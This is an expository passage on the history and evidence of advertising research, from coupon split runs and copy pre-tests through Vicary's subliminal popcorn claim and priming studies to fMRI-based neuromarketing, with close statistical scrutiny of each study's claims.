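The coupon method lost some of its standing once advertisers looked at who was replying. Bristol-Myers, the maker of Ipana toothpaste, surveyed the people who returned its coupons. *The History of Copytesting* reports that the great majority were habitual coupon clippers and that many already used the product. Hopkins had told advertisers that their existing customers didn't read their advertisements, and that a company could call its own product poison month after month without those customers noticing. He had also checked for people who claimed the same sample twice and found that they cost less than the checking did, but that check wouldn't have caught someone who sent in one coupon for each of many products.

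Habitual clippers can hide a real improvement. Suppose 240 of the 300 replies in the split run come from people who will answer any free offer, and 60 come from people the advertiser might win as customers. A headline that works 20 percent better on those possible customers brings 72 of them instead of 60, so the total rises by only 4 percent, from 300 to 312. The advertiser now needs about five times as many copies to detect the improvement as it would without the clippers. It may also pick the wrong headline, if the word "free" in larger type attracts more clippers.

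For a while, advertisers asked likely buyers which of several advertisements they thought best, since they could do this before paying for space. By the early 1930s this method too had fallen out of favor, because researchers doubted that people could judge which advertisement would make them buy. Researchers then developed less direct questions. In recall tests they asked people what they remembered of an advertisement, and in the theater tests of the 1950s they asked people to choose among brands before and after watching commercials. The change in choices became known as persuasion. These pre-tests were cheap and fast, and they suited television commercials, which had no coupons.

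### Which pre-tests predicted sales

In 1977 it was still unclear whether such answers predicted sales. That year Ted Dunn proposed at a conference of the Advertising Research Foundation, an industry body, that advertisers pool their old test results to find out. Haley and Baldinger's *The ARF Copy Research Validity Project* reports that three years of searching the files turned up little that was usable, and that the committee then found an experiment covering every aspect of the question would cost about $2 billion. It settled for a much smaller one.

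The researchers looked for pairs of commercials for the same brand that advertisers had already compared in split-cable tests, in which matched households see different commercials and testers record what each household buys. They kept only pairs in which one commercial clearly outsold the other. They wanted ten such pairs, and by 1989 they had five, all for established packaged goods. The better commercial in each pair had sold 8 to 41 percent more. The team then showed all ten commercials to people who had never seen them, using six test methods and interviewing between 12,000 and 15,000 people. The table gives some results for measures taken after people had seen the commercial. A difference counts as significant if it favors the better seller and passes a lenient threshold, the 80 percent level.

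| What people were asked | Picked the better seller | Picked it by a significant margin |
|---|---|---|
| Is this one of the best advertisements you've seen recently? | 93% | 40% |
| How much did you like it? | 87% | 60% |
| Which brand was the commercial for, given only the type of product? | 87% | 47% |
| How would you rate the brand overall? (persuasion) | 84% | 37% |
| Which brand of this product comes to mind first? | 73% | 33% |
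| What was the main point? | 60% | 40% |

Liking's strength as a predictor surprised people in the industry, who generally thought that an advertisement's job was to sell and that it didn't matter much whether anyone enjoyed it. People could like a commercial for being informative as well as for being entertaining. *The History of Copytesting* calls liking and recall stronger predictors than any measure of persuasion, but five pairs are too few to support that claim. The 87 percent for liking is 13 correct answers out of 15, and the 84 percent for the overall brand rating is about 16 out of 19. Each total counts the same five pairs repeatedly under different test methods, so the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Haley and Baldinger say that nobody can reject any measure based on their results.

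They also point out that a worthless measure has one chance in 32 of picking all five winners. They list 32 measures, so about one should do it by luck in any one test method, and about three at most across the three laboratory methods. Seven measures did it in at least one of those three. Pre-tests probably contain some information about sales, but the seven aren't independent evidence, because similar questions draw similar answers.

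The selection of pairs matters more, because the team rejected pairs of commercials whose sales differed by only one or two percentage points, and a pre-test picks the better commercial less often when the two are close. Krieger and colleagues considered a pre-test for television campaigns with a correlation of 0.5 between scores and profit. It would pick the better of two randomly chosen campaigns about two times in three.

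### Capital One and the mass mailing test

Direct mail kept the strengths of the coupon and removed the limit of two versions at a time. A company with a mailing list can send a different letter to each random slice of it. The credit card company Capital One did this on a very large scale. American Banker's *Capital One Fanaticism Works* (2001) reports that the company ran more than 46,000 tests of products, prices, marketing, distribution channels and service in the previous year, and about 140,000 in five years. If all 140,000 had been variants of one letter, they would have amounted to about 17 bits of selection, against 5.6 for the fifty plans that Hopkins tried, also over five years. But the tests covered many questions, so the real figure for any single decision was much lower.

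The company was sending about 300 million pieces of mail a quarter, or 1.2 billion a year. That is about 26,000 pieces per test, assuming that every piece belonged to one test and every test used the mail. Across the industry, 0.6 percent of mailings led to an application. At that rate, two versions sharing 26,000 pieces equally would draw about 78 applications each, enough to detect a difference of about 45 percent between them. Running more tests therefore didn't by itself make any of them more precise.

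Capital One's accounts had grown by more than 40 percent a year since 1995 without acquisitions, far faster than those of its competitors. Its chief executive, Richard Fairbank, credited the culture of testing. Without a controlled comparison, the effect of testing is hard to separate from other causes. Consumers were borrowing heavily throughout the 1990s, and Capital One also chose its borrowers carefully and gave them credit lines about a quarter of the industry average. Despite its analytical approach, the company also failed in a five-year attempt to sell wireless phone service, which it abandoned in 2000.

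That same year the industry mailed a record 3.54 billion offers, and the response rate fell to its lowest level yet. American Banker takes this as a sign that direct mail was losing its impact. A person who already has three cards and gets an offer every week has less reason to answer the next one, however good the letter is.

### What content is worth against price

One letter can be used in several tests at once if each of its features is randomized independently. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues, 2010) used this design to compare the effects of an advertisement's content and the product's price. The study worked with a South African lender that made small four-month loans to working people, typically at about 200 percent interest a year. In 2003 the lender sent letters to 53,194 former clients. The interest rate, the deadline and eight other features,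 such as a photograph or a table of example loans, were chosen at random for each letter. About 8.5 percent of the clients applied before their deadline.

Every percentage point off the monthly interest rate raised applications by about 0.3 percentage points. Showing one example loan in the letter instead of four raised them by 0.68 points, not suggesting a particular use for the money by 0.59, and using a photograph of a woman instead of a man by 0.57. Each change had about the same effect as cutting the monthly rate by two points, a quarter of the average rate in the letters. On a typical loan of 1,000 rand (about $150), that cut would have cost the lender 80 rand in interest, while the photograph cost it almost nothing. Bertrand and colleagues argue that the changes worked mainly by persuasion, because these clients had borrowed from the lender before and already knew the product.

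The other features had no detectable effect on applications. These included photographs that matched the client's race or sex, a comparison with competitors' rates, a raffle for cell phones and a line saying that the staff spoke the client's language. The lender had been so confident about the language line that it insisted on sending it to most of the eligible clients. Applications rose sharply with longer deadlines, although research on procrastination had suggested that a short deadline might spur people to act. Bertrand and colleagues had chosen most of the features from a large body of laboratory research, and they call their modest success at predicting the results "sobering".

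Some of the effects are probably exaggerated. The researchers calculate that they would have needed over 300,000 letters to detect an effect equal to one point off the monthly rate, so only effects about two or three times that size could pass the usual threshold. The three successful changes passed it by a small margin, which is where the winner's curse is strongest. The features also entered the analysis as thirteen variables, enough that one false positive would be no surprise. A joint test of all the content gave a result that chance would produce about 7 percent of the time for applications and 4 percent for loans made.

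The comparison with price also depends on how little these borrowers responded to price. Cutting the interest rate by a quarter raised applications by only about 7 percent, roughly as much as the photograph did. If a 1 percent price cut had raised demand by 2 percent instead of 0.28 percent, the photograph would have had the same effect as a price cut of about 3.5 percent.

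## Motivation research and the subliminal advertising scare of 1957

American advertisers had turned to psychology for ideas half a century before the South African lender sent its letters, and with more confidence. Motivation research, which flourished in the 1940s and 1950s, looked for motives for buying that people don't state and may not know they have. It aimed to give copywriters better ideas to start from, whereas a split run helps a seller choose among advertisements it already has.

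A theory about buyers can produce better or more varied ideas, which can help a seller more than a lot of extra testing. But it can also produce worse ideas, or ideas that only sound better to the client. Sellers can find out which only by testing the resulting advertisements.

### Depth interviews

The main method was the depth interview, a long, loosely structured conversation in which people talked about a product and whatever it brought to mind. In an ordinary survey, they would say which brand they preferred and why. Some researchers also used projective tests, in which a person described somebody else or interpreted something ambiguous, on the theory that people would attribute to a stranger feelings they wouldn't admit to having themselves.

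*How to Make Money from Subliminal Advertising and Motivation Research* (Messaris, 2013) reviews two histories of the period. One history begins in 1930, when a new laundry in Vienna hired the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld to find out how to attract customers. He learned from interviews that housewives felt they ought to do the washing themselves, and that many had first sent it out during a family emergency. He advised the owners to write to every nearby household that had recently had a death. The interviews improved the choice of recipients more than the letter itself. Lazarsfeld told a business journal nearly thirty years later that business had picked up at once.

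Ernest Dichter, who had studied under Lazarsfeld and practiced as a psychoanalyst, made this kind of research famous in the United States. For his first campaign he interviewed a hundred people about Ivory soap and concluded that a bath was one of the few occasions when puritanical Americans could caress themselves. He then told Chrysler that men saw a car as either a wife or a mistress, and suggested slogans with a double meaning, such as "It fits me like a glove".

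It's hard to tell what these insights added, because copywriters had evidently come up with similar ideas without the interviews. Messaris found an Ivory advertisement from just after the First World War in which a former soldier fondly remembers rubbing lather over himself from head to foot. Glamorous women had appeared in car advertisements at least two decades before Dichter's advice.

By the mid-1950s dozens of firms and consultants sold motivation research. One practitioner, Herta Herzog, developed the group discussion that became the focus group. In 1956 Dichter's company was earning $750,000 a year from about 30 clients. Advertisers valued the advice enough to pay for it, but Messaris concludes that its contribution to sales was never clear.

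### Haire's shopping lists

The best-known projective test, which the psychologist Mason Haire published in the *Journal of Marketing* in 1950, was closer to a controlled experiment than anything Dichter did for Ivory. When interviewers asked women directly why they disliked instant coffee, most said it was the flavor, but Haire suspected another reason. He drew up two shopping lists that were identical except that one included Nescafé instant coffee and the other Maxwell House ground coffee. He gave each list to fifty women and asked them to describe the shopper who wrote it.

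Of the fifty women who saw the Nescafé list, 24 called the shopper lazy, compared with two of the fifty who saw the Maxwell House list. Twenty-four thought she planned her household badly, compared with six in the other group. Eight said the Nescafé buyer was a bad wife, and nobody said that of the Maxwell House buyer. Chance can't plausibly explain gaps this large, and the direct question had revealed none of them.

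It is less certain what the gaps meant for sales. In a follow-up, Haire compared women's answers with the contents of their pantries and found that those who thought badly of the instant coffee buyer were less likely to have instant coffee at home. That fits his explanation, but people who already use a product also tend to think well of its buyers. The other groceries may also have affected the answers. Both lists included baking powder, which suggests a woman who bakes and may make instant coffee look out of character.

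Haire's result also didn't last. Frederick Webster and Frederick von Pechmann repeated the study for the same journal in 1970 and found that the contrast had mostly disappeared. By then instant coffee was an ordinary purchase, and a seller who still relied on the original result would have been trying to overcome a prejudice that most buyers no longer held. Even a sound insight into motives needs regular rechecking.

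### Politz's criticism and the cake-mix egg

Alfred Politz, a market researcher known for his careful sampling methods, was the sharpest critic of motivation research within the trade. He argued that a few dozen long conversations can suggest a hypothesis but can't establish it, and that motivation researchers were selling hypotheses as findings. Dichter answered such critics that counting more people doesn't help if they don't know, or won't say, why they buy. By that reasoning, if women blame the flavor of instant coffee but avoid it for another reason, a survey of 10,000 of them would accurately measure only how many give flavor as an excuse.

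Haire's study supports Dichter on this point, because the direct question gave a misleading answer. But it also supports Politz, because Haire convinced people by comparing two groups and counting. An interviewer may be the right person to come up with an idea but not to judge it.

The trade's favorite success story leaves out that second step. In the usual version, cake mixes sold poorly in the 1950s because they made baking so easy that housewives felt guilty. Dichter advised General Mills to leave out the powdered egg so that the cook could add a fresh one, and sales took off. Another market researcher, James Vicary, once likened baking a cake to giving birth, according to the fact-checking website Snopes.

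The patent record doesn't fit the story that Dichter introduced the fresh egg to cake mix to ease housewives' guilt. In 1935, several years before his first American study, the Pittsburgh company P. Duff and Sons obtained a patent for a mix to which the cook added fresh eggs, and the patent already mentioned that housewives preferred them. Fresh eggs also made a better cake than the dried eggs of the time, which would explain the preference without any guilt. Dichter may well have advised General Mills to call for a fresh egg, but no comparison of sales of mixes with and without the egg seems to support the story.

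### What Packard claimed

In April 1957 the journalist Vance Packard published *The Hidden Persuaders*, a critique of motivation research that became a number-one bestseller. He wrote that large-scale efforts to channel people's unthinking habits and purchasing decisions were under way, "often with impressive success", and typically worked beneath people's awareness. He thought the worst offense of the "depth manipulators" was trying to invade the privacy of people's minds.

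Packard got most of his information about the successes of motivation research from the people selling it, but he was more careful about the evidence than his reputation suggests. His next-to-last chapter, "The Question of Validity", reports that motivation researchers sometimes didn't check their findings by conventional methods. It quotes a marketing director at the Pabst brewery who mocked "crystal gazers" for trying to prove that people buy things because they subconsciously hate their fathers. Packard reaches no verdict in the chapter, observing only that marketers would have dropped motivation research if they had had something better.

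Messaris argues that claims like Dichter's survived because nobody could disprove them. It's hard to imagine what evidence would refute the statement that men see cars as wives or mistresses. An advertiser could still have tested whether such research improved its advertisements by having some written using the interviews and others without them, then comparing the replies in split runs.

### Vicary's press conference

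Subliminal advertising presents a message too briefly or too faintly for people to notice it. Packard had written a little about "subthreshold effects". According to Rogers and Smith's *Public Perceptions of Subliminal Advertising*, he was the first to popularize the term. He repeated a 1956 London newspaper story about ice cream advertisements flashed on the screen of a New Jersey cinema. His book came out more than four months before Vicary's experiment became public, though some later accounts say the book describes it.

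Vicary made his announcement at a press conference in New York on September 12, 1957. The *Wall Street Journal* reported it the next day, and *Under the Threshold* (Radford, 2007) quotes that report at length. Vicary's new firm, the Subliminal Projection Company, claimed to have installed a special projector in a New Jersey cinema, later identified as one in Fort Lee. It said the projector had flashed messages about every five seconds during films for six weeks, urging people to eat popcorn and drink Coca-Cola. According to the firm, 45,699 people had attended without knowing about the messages, and sales had risen 18.1 percent for Coca-Cola and 57.7 percent for popcorn.

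Later accounts changed these numbers. *Advertising Age* gave the popcorn increase as 57.5 percent that same month, and writers have used both figures since. *Eat Popcorn*, a 2022 article about priming research, puts it at 37 percent. An article in B&T, an Australian trade magazine, swaps the popcorn and cola figures, giving popcorn 18.1 percent and cola 57.7. This is almost certainly a mistake, since all the 1957 reports give popcorn the larger rise.

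Accounts also differ on the length of the flash. *Advertising Age* reported flashes of up to 1/3,000 of a second. Scientific American's *How Advertisements Manipulate Behavior* gives three milliseconds, which is nine times as long.

Even as originally reported, Vicary's test could not have shown what he claimed. Saegert points out in *Advertising, Subliminal* that Vicary reported no control group and no earlier sales under similar conditions, such as the weather, the hour or the type of audience. Extra sales caused by a hot spell or a popular film would have looked like an effect of the messages. It was also unclear whether more people were buying, regular buyers were buying more, or Pepsi drinkers were switching to Coke.

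Rogers (1992), a psychology student near New York at the time, recalls that Vicary's press release described the two messages as running on alternate nights. That schedule would have provided a simple control, because popcorn sales on nights with the cola message could be compared with sales on nights with the popcorn message. Vicary never published such a comparison.

The claimed effect on popcorn sales was also very large. Vicary said that two words nobody could see had raised sales by more than the gap in any of the five pairs of television commercials that the Advertising Research Foundation later picked for their clear differences in sales.

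### The failed demonstrations and the admission

Other people tried the technique within weeks. WTWO, a television station in Bangor, Maine, superimposed "WRITE W-TWO" on one frame in every 250 during some of its programs to see whether viewers would send more mail. According to Broadcasting's *New Subliminal Era Slips In While Audience Not Looking*, the station ran the message on some weekdays and not others, then switched the days the following week. This design made the test a better experiment than Vicary's. After two months, the station's president, Murray Carpenter, said, "We can't yet tell if it does anything."

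On January 13, 1958, Vicary demonstrated his process in Washington for members of Congress and the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting. Motion Picture Daily (1958) reported that "Eat popcorn" appeared every five seconds for a twentieth of a second, and that no observer saw it. That is 150 times as long as the 1/3,000 of a second reported in September, and long enough to read a bright, clear word, so the words must have gone unseen mainly because they were faint. Engineers at the commission had already doubted that television could show anything for 1/3,000 of a second, since a single frame lasts a thirtieth of a second.

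Senator Charles Potter said during the screening, "I think I want a hot dog." According to Elliston's *The Subliminal Scares*, Vicary now told officials that his invention was "a very weak persuader". He also proposed that stations announce any subliminal message in advance and show it visibly. He may have been sincere, but he also had a motive to reassure officials because he was seeking permission to go on television.

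A half-hour demonstration for about 300 broadcasters and advertising people in San Francisco the next month had no visible effect either, according to Television Digest (1958). The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation then flashed "Phone now" hundreds of times to a national audience during a popular Sunday program. The Straight Dope's *Does subliminal advertising work?* reports that telephone use didn't rise. The network asked viewers to guess the message, and none of the nearly 500 who wrote in got it right. Almost half said they had felt hungry or thirsty, as someone who had read about Vicary's cinema would expect to. People who know the story can therefore report these feelings without any message getting through.

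The president of the Psychological Corporation, a testing company, challenged Vicary to repeat his experiment under controlled conditions, and the repeat did not produce the increases. By mid-1958 the American networks and the broadcasters' association had banned the technique.

In a 1962 interview with *Advertising Age*, Vicary called the whole thing a gimmick and said that he had only a small amount of data, "too small to be meaningful" (quoted in Ornes, 2008, *Whatever Happened to . . . Subliminal Advertising?*). Later writers often say that he admitted fabricating the results, as Appel does in *Of Sex and Ice Cubes*, which adds that some critics doubt he ever ran the test. His 1962 words clearly support only an admission of exaggeration. The reported audience of 45,699 in six weeks would also mean nearly 1,100 people a day, a lot for one suburban cinema. Whether he exaggerated or invented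 them, the rises of 18.1 and 57.7 percent can't be used as evidence.

### Subliminal priming in the laboratory

Although Vicary's claim failed, later experiments found that people can be affected by things they don't notice. Psychologists study this with subliminal priming, in which they flash a word or picture too quickly for conscious recognition and look for a change in what the person does next. By 1996 Anthony Greenwald and his colleagues had a method that reliably detected such changes. They found that the influence of a single word was gone in about a tenth of a second, as the University of Washington's *UW psychologists develop first reproducible method showing subliminal messages can influence behavior* (1996) reported. Greenwald thought that two-word messages like Vicary's were too complex for unconscious thought to decipher.

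Evidence for an effect in advertising was much weaker. A widely cited 1970 experiment by Del Hawkins seemed to show one, but he withdrew the claim after he and Sharon Beatty failed to replicate it in 1989. In 1996 Charles Trappey combined the studies of consumers' choices and found an average correlation of about 0.06 between the hidden message and the choice, a result Saegert summarizes as negligible. The message explained about a third of 1 percent of the variation in what people chose.

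An effect that explains only a small share of variation can still be profitable for a seller, as the advertising in the Yahoo example was, though it explained far less. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because spending in shops varies far more than choices in a laboratory. Trappey's average also can't show whether an effect survives outside the laboratory, which is what matters.

More recent studies tested when priming might work. In 2001 Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues flashed "cola" and "drink" at students during an attention test. Afterward the students were more likely to ask for a drink, but not more likely to ask for cola. John Karremans, Wolfgang Stroebe and Jasper Claus suspected that cola was a poor choice because it already comes to mind easily. In 2006 they flashed "Lipton Ice", the name of an iced tea, for 23 milliseconds at a time, while a control group saw nonsense syllables.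 Each person then chose between Lipton Ice and mineral water.

Stroebe describes the results in Scientific American. In the first experiment, people who had seen the brand chose it far more often, but only if they were thirsty. In the second, the researchers gave half the volunteers salt drops to make them thirsty.

| | Chose Lipton Ice after the hidden brand name | Chose it after nonsense syllables |
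|---|---|---|
| Thirsty | More than 80% | 30% |
| Not thirsty | About half | 20% |

In the table, the hidden name raised the choice of Lipton Ice by about 50 percentage points among thirsty volunteers and about 30 points among the others, which doesn't fit the usual summary that priming works only on thirsty people. With 105 volunteers, or about 26 per group, the margin of error on the difference between those two effects is about 34 points, so the second experiment alone can't show that thirst mattered.

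The winner's curse probably also inflated the 50-point figure, since there were so few volunteers. In 2011 the same group and two colleagues reported that the priming worked only on thirsty people who liked Lipton Ice but didn't usually drink it. If so, it moved people toward a drink they were already fairly willing to choose.

Christina Bermeitinger and colleagues added some support in 2009, when they found that the more tired people were, the more they favored an invented brand of dextrose pill whose logo they had seen subliminally. But other laboratories have since failed to replicate many priming studies from these years. In 1998 Dijksterhuis reported that thinking about professors improved people's scores on trivia questions, and a large joint replication in 2018 found almost no such effect. His experiment didn't use hidden words, so the failed replication doesn't refute the drink studies,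 but it is a reason to wait for large independent replications before believing a jump from 30 to 80 percent.

### From the laboratory to the shop

Even if the Lipton Ice result is real, the effect would probably be smaller in a cinema. The volunteers were thirsty, had seen the name moments before, and had only two drinks to choose from, whereas moviegoers have more choices and have to pay. If one moviegoer in 20 is thirsty and likes the brand without usually buying it, a 50-percentage-point shift in that group would add 2.5 sales per 100 moviegoers. Stroebe thinks the message has to come close to the decision, so showing it to television viewers who shop three days later would probably add no sales.

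A seller also has to compare a hidden message with other uses of the same few seconds of screen time. Messaris notes that researchers had compared hidden messages with no message, but not with the same message shown openly. The advertising executive Walter Weir had raised this problem in 1957, arguing in *Subliminal Projection* that a weak impulse costs exactly as much to broadcast as a strong one, so a businessman should choose the strong one.

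The best argument for hiding a message is that people can't resist what they don't notice. Hiding it would help if open selling provoked enough resistance to outweigh its greater strength. The nearest evidence suggests that it doesn't. In an experiment that placed brands in a specially made video game, obvious placements were easier to remember and made the product no less appealing. One game can't settle the matter, but nobody has shown that a hidden advertisement sells more than a visible one.

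### Fear without measurement

Public alarm was based on Vicary's claims and hardly at all on measurements. By November 1957, about 20 members of Congress had asked the commission about the technique because of one press conference, according to Broadcasting Telecasting (1957). That same month, the National Association of Radio and Television Broadcasters asked its 300 member stations not to use it. In a memo, the association said it was concerned about advertising that left people unable to "exercise conscious control" over whether to accept a message. Britain and Australia banned the technique. Fullerton (2010), in *A virtual social H‐bomb*, calls many of the reactions "fearful and wildly overblown" and attributes them to the anxious intellectual climate in the United States.

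Ordinary viewers were calmer than editorial writers. In a May 1958 survey, about 42 percent of people had heard of subliminal advertising. Half of those thought it ethical, and 69 percent said they would watch a program even if they knew it contained hidden messages. By 1994, more than thirty years after Vicary's admission, at least three-quarters of American adults still believed that advertisers used subliminal messages, according to Rogers and Seiler's *The Answer is No*. The paper's survey of people in the industry found that advertisers did not use them.

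Vicary's company soon went out of business, but motivation research, whose claims were harder to check, benefited from the publicity. *The Hidden Persuaders* made Dichter a celebrity, and he eventually wrote to Packard to thank him for the work it had brought in.

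## Brain measurements in advertising research

Motivation researchers distrusted what buyers said about themselves but still relied on conversation for evidence. Other researchers looked for evidence in physical responses. In the early 1930s, Darrell Lucas and James Weinland of New York University connected students to a psychogalvanometer, a kind of lie detector, and showed them printed advertisements. Others traced the path of readers' eyes across a page. Neither method became common at the time, but versions of both are still in use.

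Neuromarketing is the commercial use of brain and body measurements to find out how people respond to advertisements and products. *I DARE* (Bilucaglia, Zito and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes it from consumer neuroscience, the academic research behind it. Both fields took shape in the early 2000s, although researchers had been recording brain activity in response to advertisements since the 1970s.

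### What the instruments record

Venkatraman, Dimoka and colleagues (2015) used all the common instruments in one study of television commercials. The table describes four of them, based on that paper.

| Instrument | What it records | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | Changes in blood oxygen, which follow activity anywhere in the brain | Timing is accurate only to a few seconds, and the person has to lie still in a scanner |
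| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity near the brain's surface, through electrodes on the scalp | Misses activity deep in the brain |
| Skin conductance | Slight increases in sweat, a sign of arousal | Can't distinguish pleasant from unpleasant arousal |
| Eye tracking | Where the eyes rest, and for how long | Doesn't reveal what the person thinks of what she sees |

According to *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, fMRI is the most popular tool for forecasting the behavior of large groups because it can detect activity deep in the brain, including in some regions that respond to rewards.

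### The claim about forecasting

Knutson and Genevsky (2018), in *Neuroforecasting Aggregate Choice*, use "neuroforecasting" to mean predicting the behavior of one group of people from the brain activity of another. The strong claim is that scans of a few dozen people predict a market's response better than the same people's answers do. A weaker claim, that scans improve predictions made from those answers, would be enough for a seller if the improvement were worth the price.

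Neither claim implies control over anyone. The seller makes several advertisements as usual, measures how a small group of volunteers reacts to each, and runs the one with the strongest signal. Buyers are not scanned, and they can ignore the advertisement like any other. The brain signal is a proxy for sales, like a coupon count or a liking score, and is better than those only if it tracks sales more closely.

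### Songs and their later sales

*A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) tested the strong claim on music. In late 2006 the researchers downloaded 120 songs by unsigned or little-known musicians from MySpace and played 15-second clips to 32 adolescents in an fMRI scanner. Each adolescent heard 60 songs and rated them from one to five stars, and 27 produced usable scans. More than three years later, the researchers found sales figures for 87 of the songs.

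Activity in the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that responds to rewards, had a correlation of 0.32 with the logarithm of sales and explained about 10 percent of its variation. The star ratings had a correlation of 0.11, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and explained about 1 percent.

Berns and Moore suggest that rating a song takes extra mental steps, such as comparing it with other songs and guessing how much one will enjoy it later, and that each step can distort the answer. They also concede that a more detailed questionnaire might have predicted sales better. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain because, with 87 songs, the margin of error on each is about 0.2, so the ranges overlap. Album sales also dominated the sales figures, and people buy albums for other songs and for the band's reputation.

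The researchers also tried to sort hits from non-hits, defining a hit as 15,000 copies. Their model correctly identified 80 percent of the non-hits but only 30 percent of the hits. They cite an estimate that about 10 percent of new releases make a profit. Suppose the model worked equally well at picking profitable releases, and a record label tested 100 songs, ten of them profitable. The model would pick three of the profitable songs and 18 of the others. If the label released only those 21, its success rate would rise from 10 to about 14 percent, but it would miss seven profitable songs. Discover's *What Makes a Song Commercially Successful?* quotes the Caltech neuroeconomist Antonio Rangel as saying, "I would not invest in a company based on this."

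### Six kinds of measure and 26 commercials

Venkatraman and colleagues ran the most direct test on advertising, with funding from the Advertising Research Foundation and six companies. They showed 37 thirty-second television commercials to 277 people in four groups. One group of 186 answered questions, drawn mostly from the foundation's earlier work on pre-tests, and some of them also took a reaction-time test meant to reveal attitudes they might not state. Another 29 had their eye movements, heart rate, breathing and skin conductance recorded, 33 went into an fMRI scanner, and 29 wore EEG electrodes. For 26 of the commercials, the researchers also had estimates of advertising elasticity, most of which they calculated from the companies' sales records.

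They then tested how much of the variation in elasticity each kind of measure explained. The company a commercial belonged to explained about 31 percent alone, after adjustment for the number of variables. Adding the survey answers raised this to about 54 percent, a larger gain than from adding any other single kind of measure. The table shows the result of adding each of the other kinds to the survey answers.

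| Added to company and survey answers | Variation explained (adjusted) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% |
| Reaction-time test | 58% |
| EEG | 52% |
| Eye tracking | 50% |
| Heart rate, breathing and skin conductance | 38% |
| fMRI | 86% |

Only the gain from fMRI was statistically significant. Of the four brain regions in the model, only the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, had a clear effect. The study therefore supports the weaker claim, that scans add to answers. It contradicts the strong one, because answers alone did better than scans alone.

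The 86 percent figure is hard to trust. The model has 19 coefficients estimated from only 26 commercials, and the researchers didn't test it on other commercials. The elasticities are also very noisy. For the travel company in the study, the five estimates run from 0.10 to 0.16 with standard errors of 0.05 to 0.13, so the differences among its commercials could be entirely chance. Brain measurements couldn't reliably predict chance differences, so a model that fits them this well is probably fitting some of the noise. After a correction for testing five kinds of measure, the evidence for fMRI falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

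### Crowdfunding and online video

*When Brain Beats Behavior* (Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson, 2017) compared brain scans with choices that could cost people money. The researchers gave 30 volunteers $5 each and showed them 36 documentary film projects from the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. The volunteers decided in the scanner whether to fund each project, and one randomly chosen decision counted for real. Over the following weeks, 18 of the projects reached their funding goals.

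The volunteers' ratings predicted their own decisions with 86 percent accuracy, compared with 58 percent for their brain activity. Brain activity was better at predicting the outcome on the website. A model using activity in a few brain regions was right 59.1 percent of the time, compared with 52.9 percent for a model using ratings and choices. When the study was repeated with 32 other people and 36 other projects, the figures were 61.1 and 55.8 percent.

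These are small margins on few projects. An accuracy of 59.1 percent is about 21 projects out of 36, and someone tossing a coin would get at least that many right about one time in five. Genevsky and colleagues put the probability of a chance result at under 1 percent, but only 36 projects had an outcome to forecast. In the repetition, 22 of the 36 projects failed, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1 percent of the time. In the original study, projects with a face in the picture succeeded 83 percent of the time and those with a place 17 percent, so guessing from the picture alone would have been right about 72 percent of the time, although nobody knew that rule beforehand. The brain result still held up after a statistical adjustment for the type of picture.

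*Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (Genevsky, Tong and Knutson, 2025) explains why a group's brain activity can forecast a market better than the group's choices do. It divides the value a person sees in something into a part that most people share and a part specific to that person. Two people may be equally interested in a film, but one may decline to watch it because she dislikes subtitles. If the nucleus accumbens mostly reflects the shared part, an average of 30 people's scans will contain less personal noise than an average of their choices. It will also lose less accuracy as a forecast when the volunteers are unlike the market, as Stanford students often are.

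Genevsky and colleagues compared brain scans and choices from volunteers in two studies, a repeat of the crowdfunding experiment and a study of 32 YouTube videos, with the preferences of 2,956 and 992 people recruited online. The scans explained 25 percent of the variation in the online group's preferences for crowdfunding and 22 percent for the videos, while the volunteers' own choices explained 10 percent and less than 1 percent. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the online group most similar to the volunteers, choices explained 19 percent of the variation for crowdfunding and scans explained 21 percent. For the videos, choices explained almost nothing in any part of the online group. Scanning 20 to 25 people seemed to be enough to forecast the larger group's preferences.

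This fits the explanation, but the online group is a doubtful substitute for a market. Its preferences had correlations of only 0.12 and 0.24 with outcomes on the real websites. A seller can also find out what 3,000 people in an online panel prefer by asking them. Rotterdam School of Management (2025), Genevsky's employer, nevertheless told marketers that they could predict which products will succeed by scanning a few dozen people.

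Cooper, Coronel and colleagues (2025), in *Brain activity explains message effectiveness*, pooled the raw data from 16 fMRI studies, with 572 people and 739 messages from marketing, health campaigns and other fields. Activity in regions involved in reward and in thinking about other people was associated with more effective messages. It also added information about how large audiences responded, beyond what the volunteers themselves said. This is the best evidence for the weaker claim, but it isn't an independent replication, because Genevsky, Knutson, Yoon and Venkatraman are among its authors.

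The predictive brain region also varies between studies. Research on health advertisements found a predictive signal in the medial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, but activity there forecast nothing in the crowdfunding studies. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Brain Activity Reveals What Makes Persuasive Messages Stick*, the researchers can't yet explain why some brain processes matter more in some contexts. A seller with a new product has to know which region to watch before the sales figures arrive, because picking the region that best matches the figures afterward risks overstating its predictive power, a problem known as the winner's curse.

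### Reading a feeling from an active region

Neuromarketers often want to know what an advertisement makes people feel, as well as whether it will sell. When they study feelings, they are most prone to reverse inference, the mistake of concluding that someone has a particular feeling because a brain region associated with it is active. The reasoning fails because most regions take part in many mental processes. Suppose a region becomes active in 80 percent of people who are anxious and 30 percent of people who aren't. If 20 people out of 100 are anxious, the region will be active in 16 of them and in 24 of the other 80, so a person who shows the activity is more likely not to be anxious.

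In Berns and Moore's study, teenagers heard each song twice, and the second time they usually saw how popular it was. Those who moved their ratings more toward the popular view had more activity in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate, two regions that respond during arousal and unpleasant feelings. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, a review of the field, describes the popularity ratings as "creating anxiety" over a mismatch with other people's tastes. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, another review, also connects the change in ratings with negative feelings. But the scans can't show whether the teenagers were anxious, surprised, or paying closer attention.

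Readings from other instruments can also be interpreted in more than one way. Some researchers interpret a difference in EEG activity between the left and right sides of the front of the brain as pleasure, and others as an urge to approach something, whether or not it is pleasant. Venkatraman and colleagues interpret activity in the ventral striatum as desire for the advertised product. But that region responds to many kinds of reward, so the activity may instead reflect enjoyment of the commercial's music or jokes.

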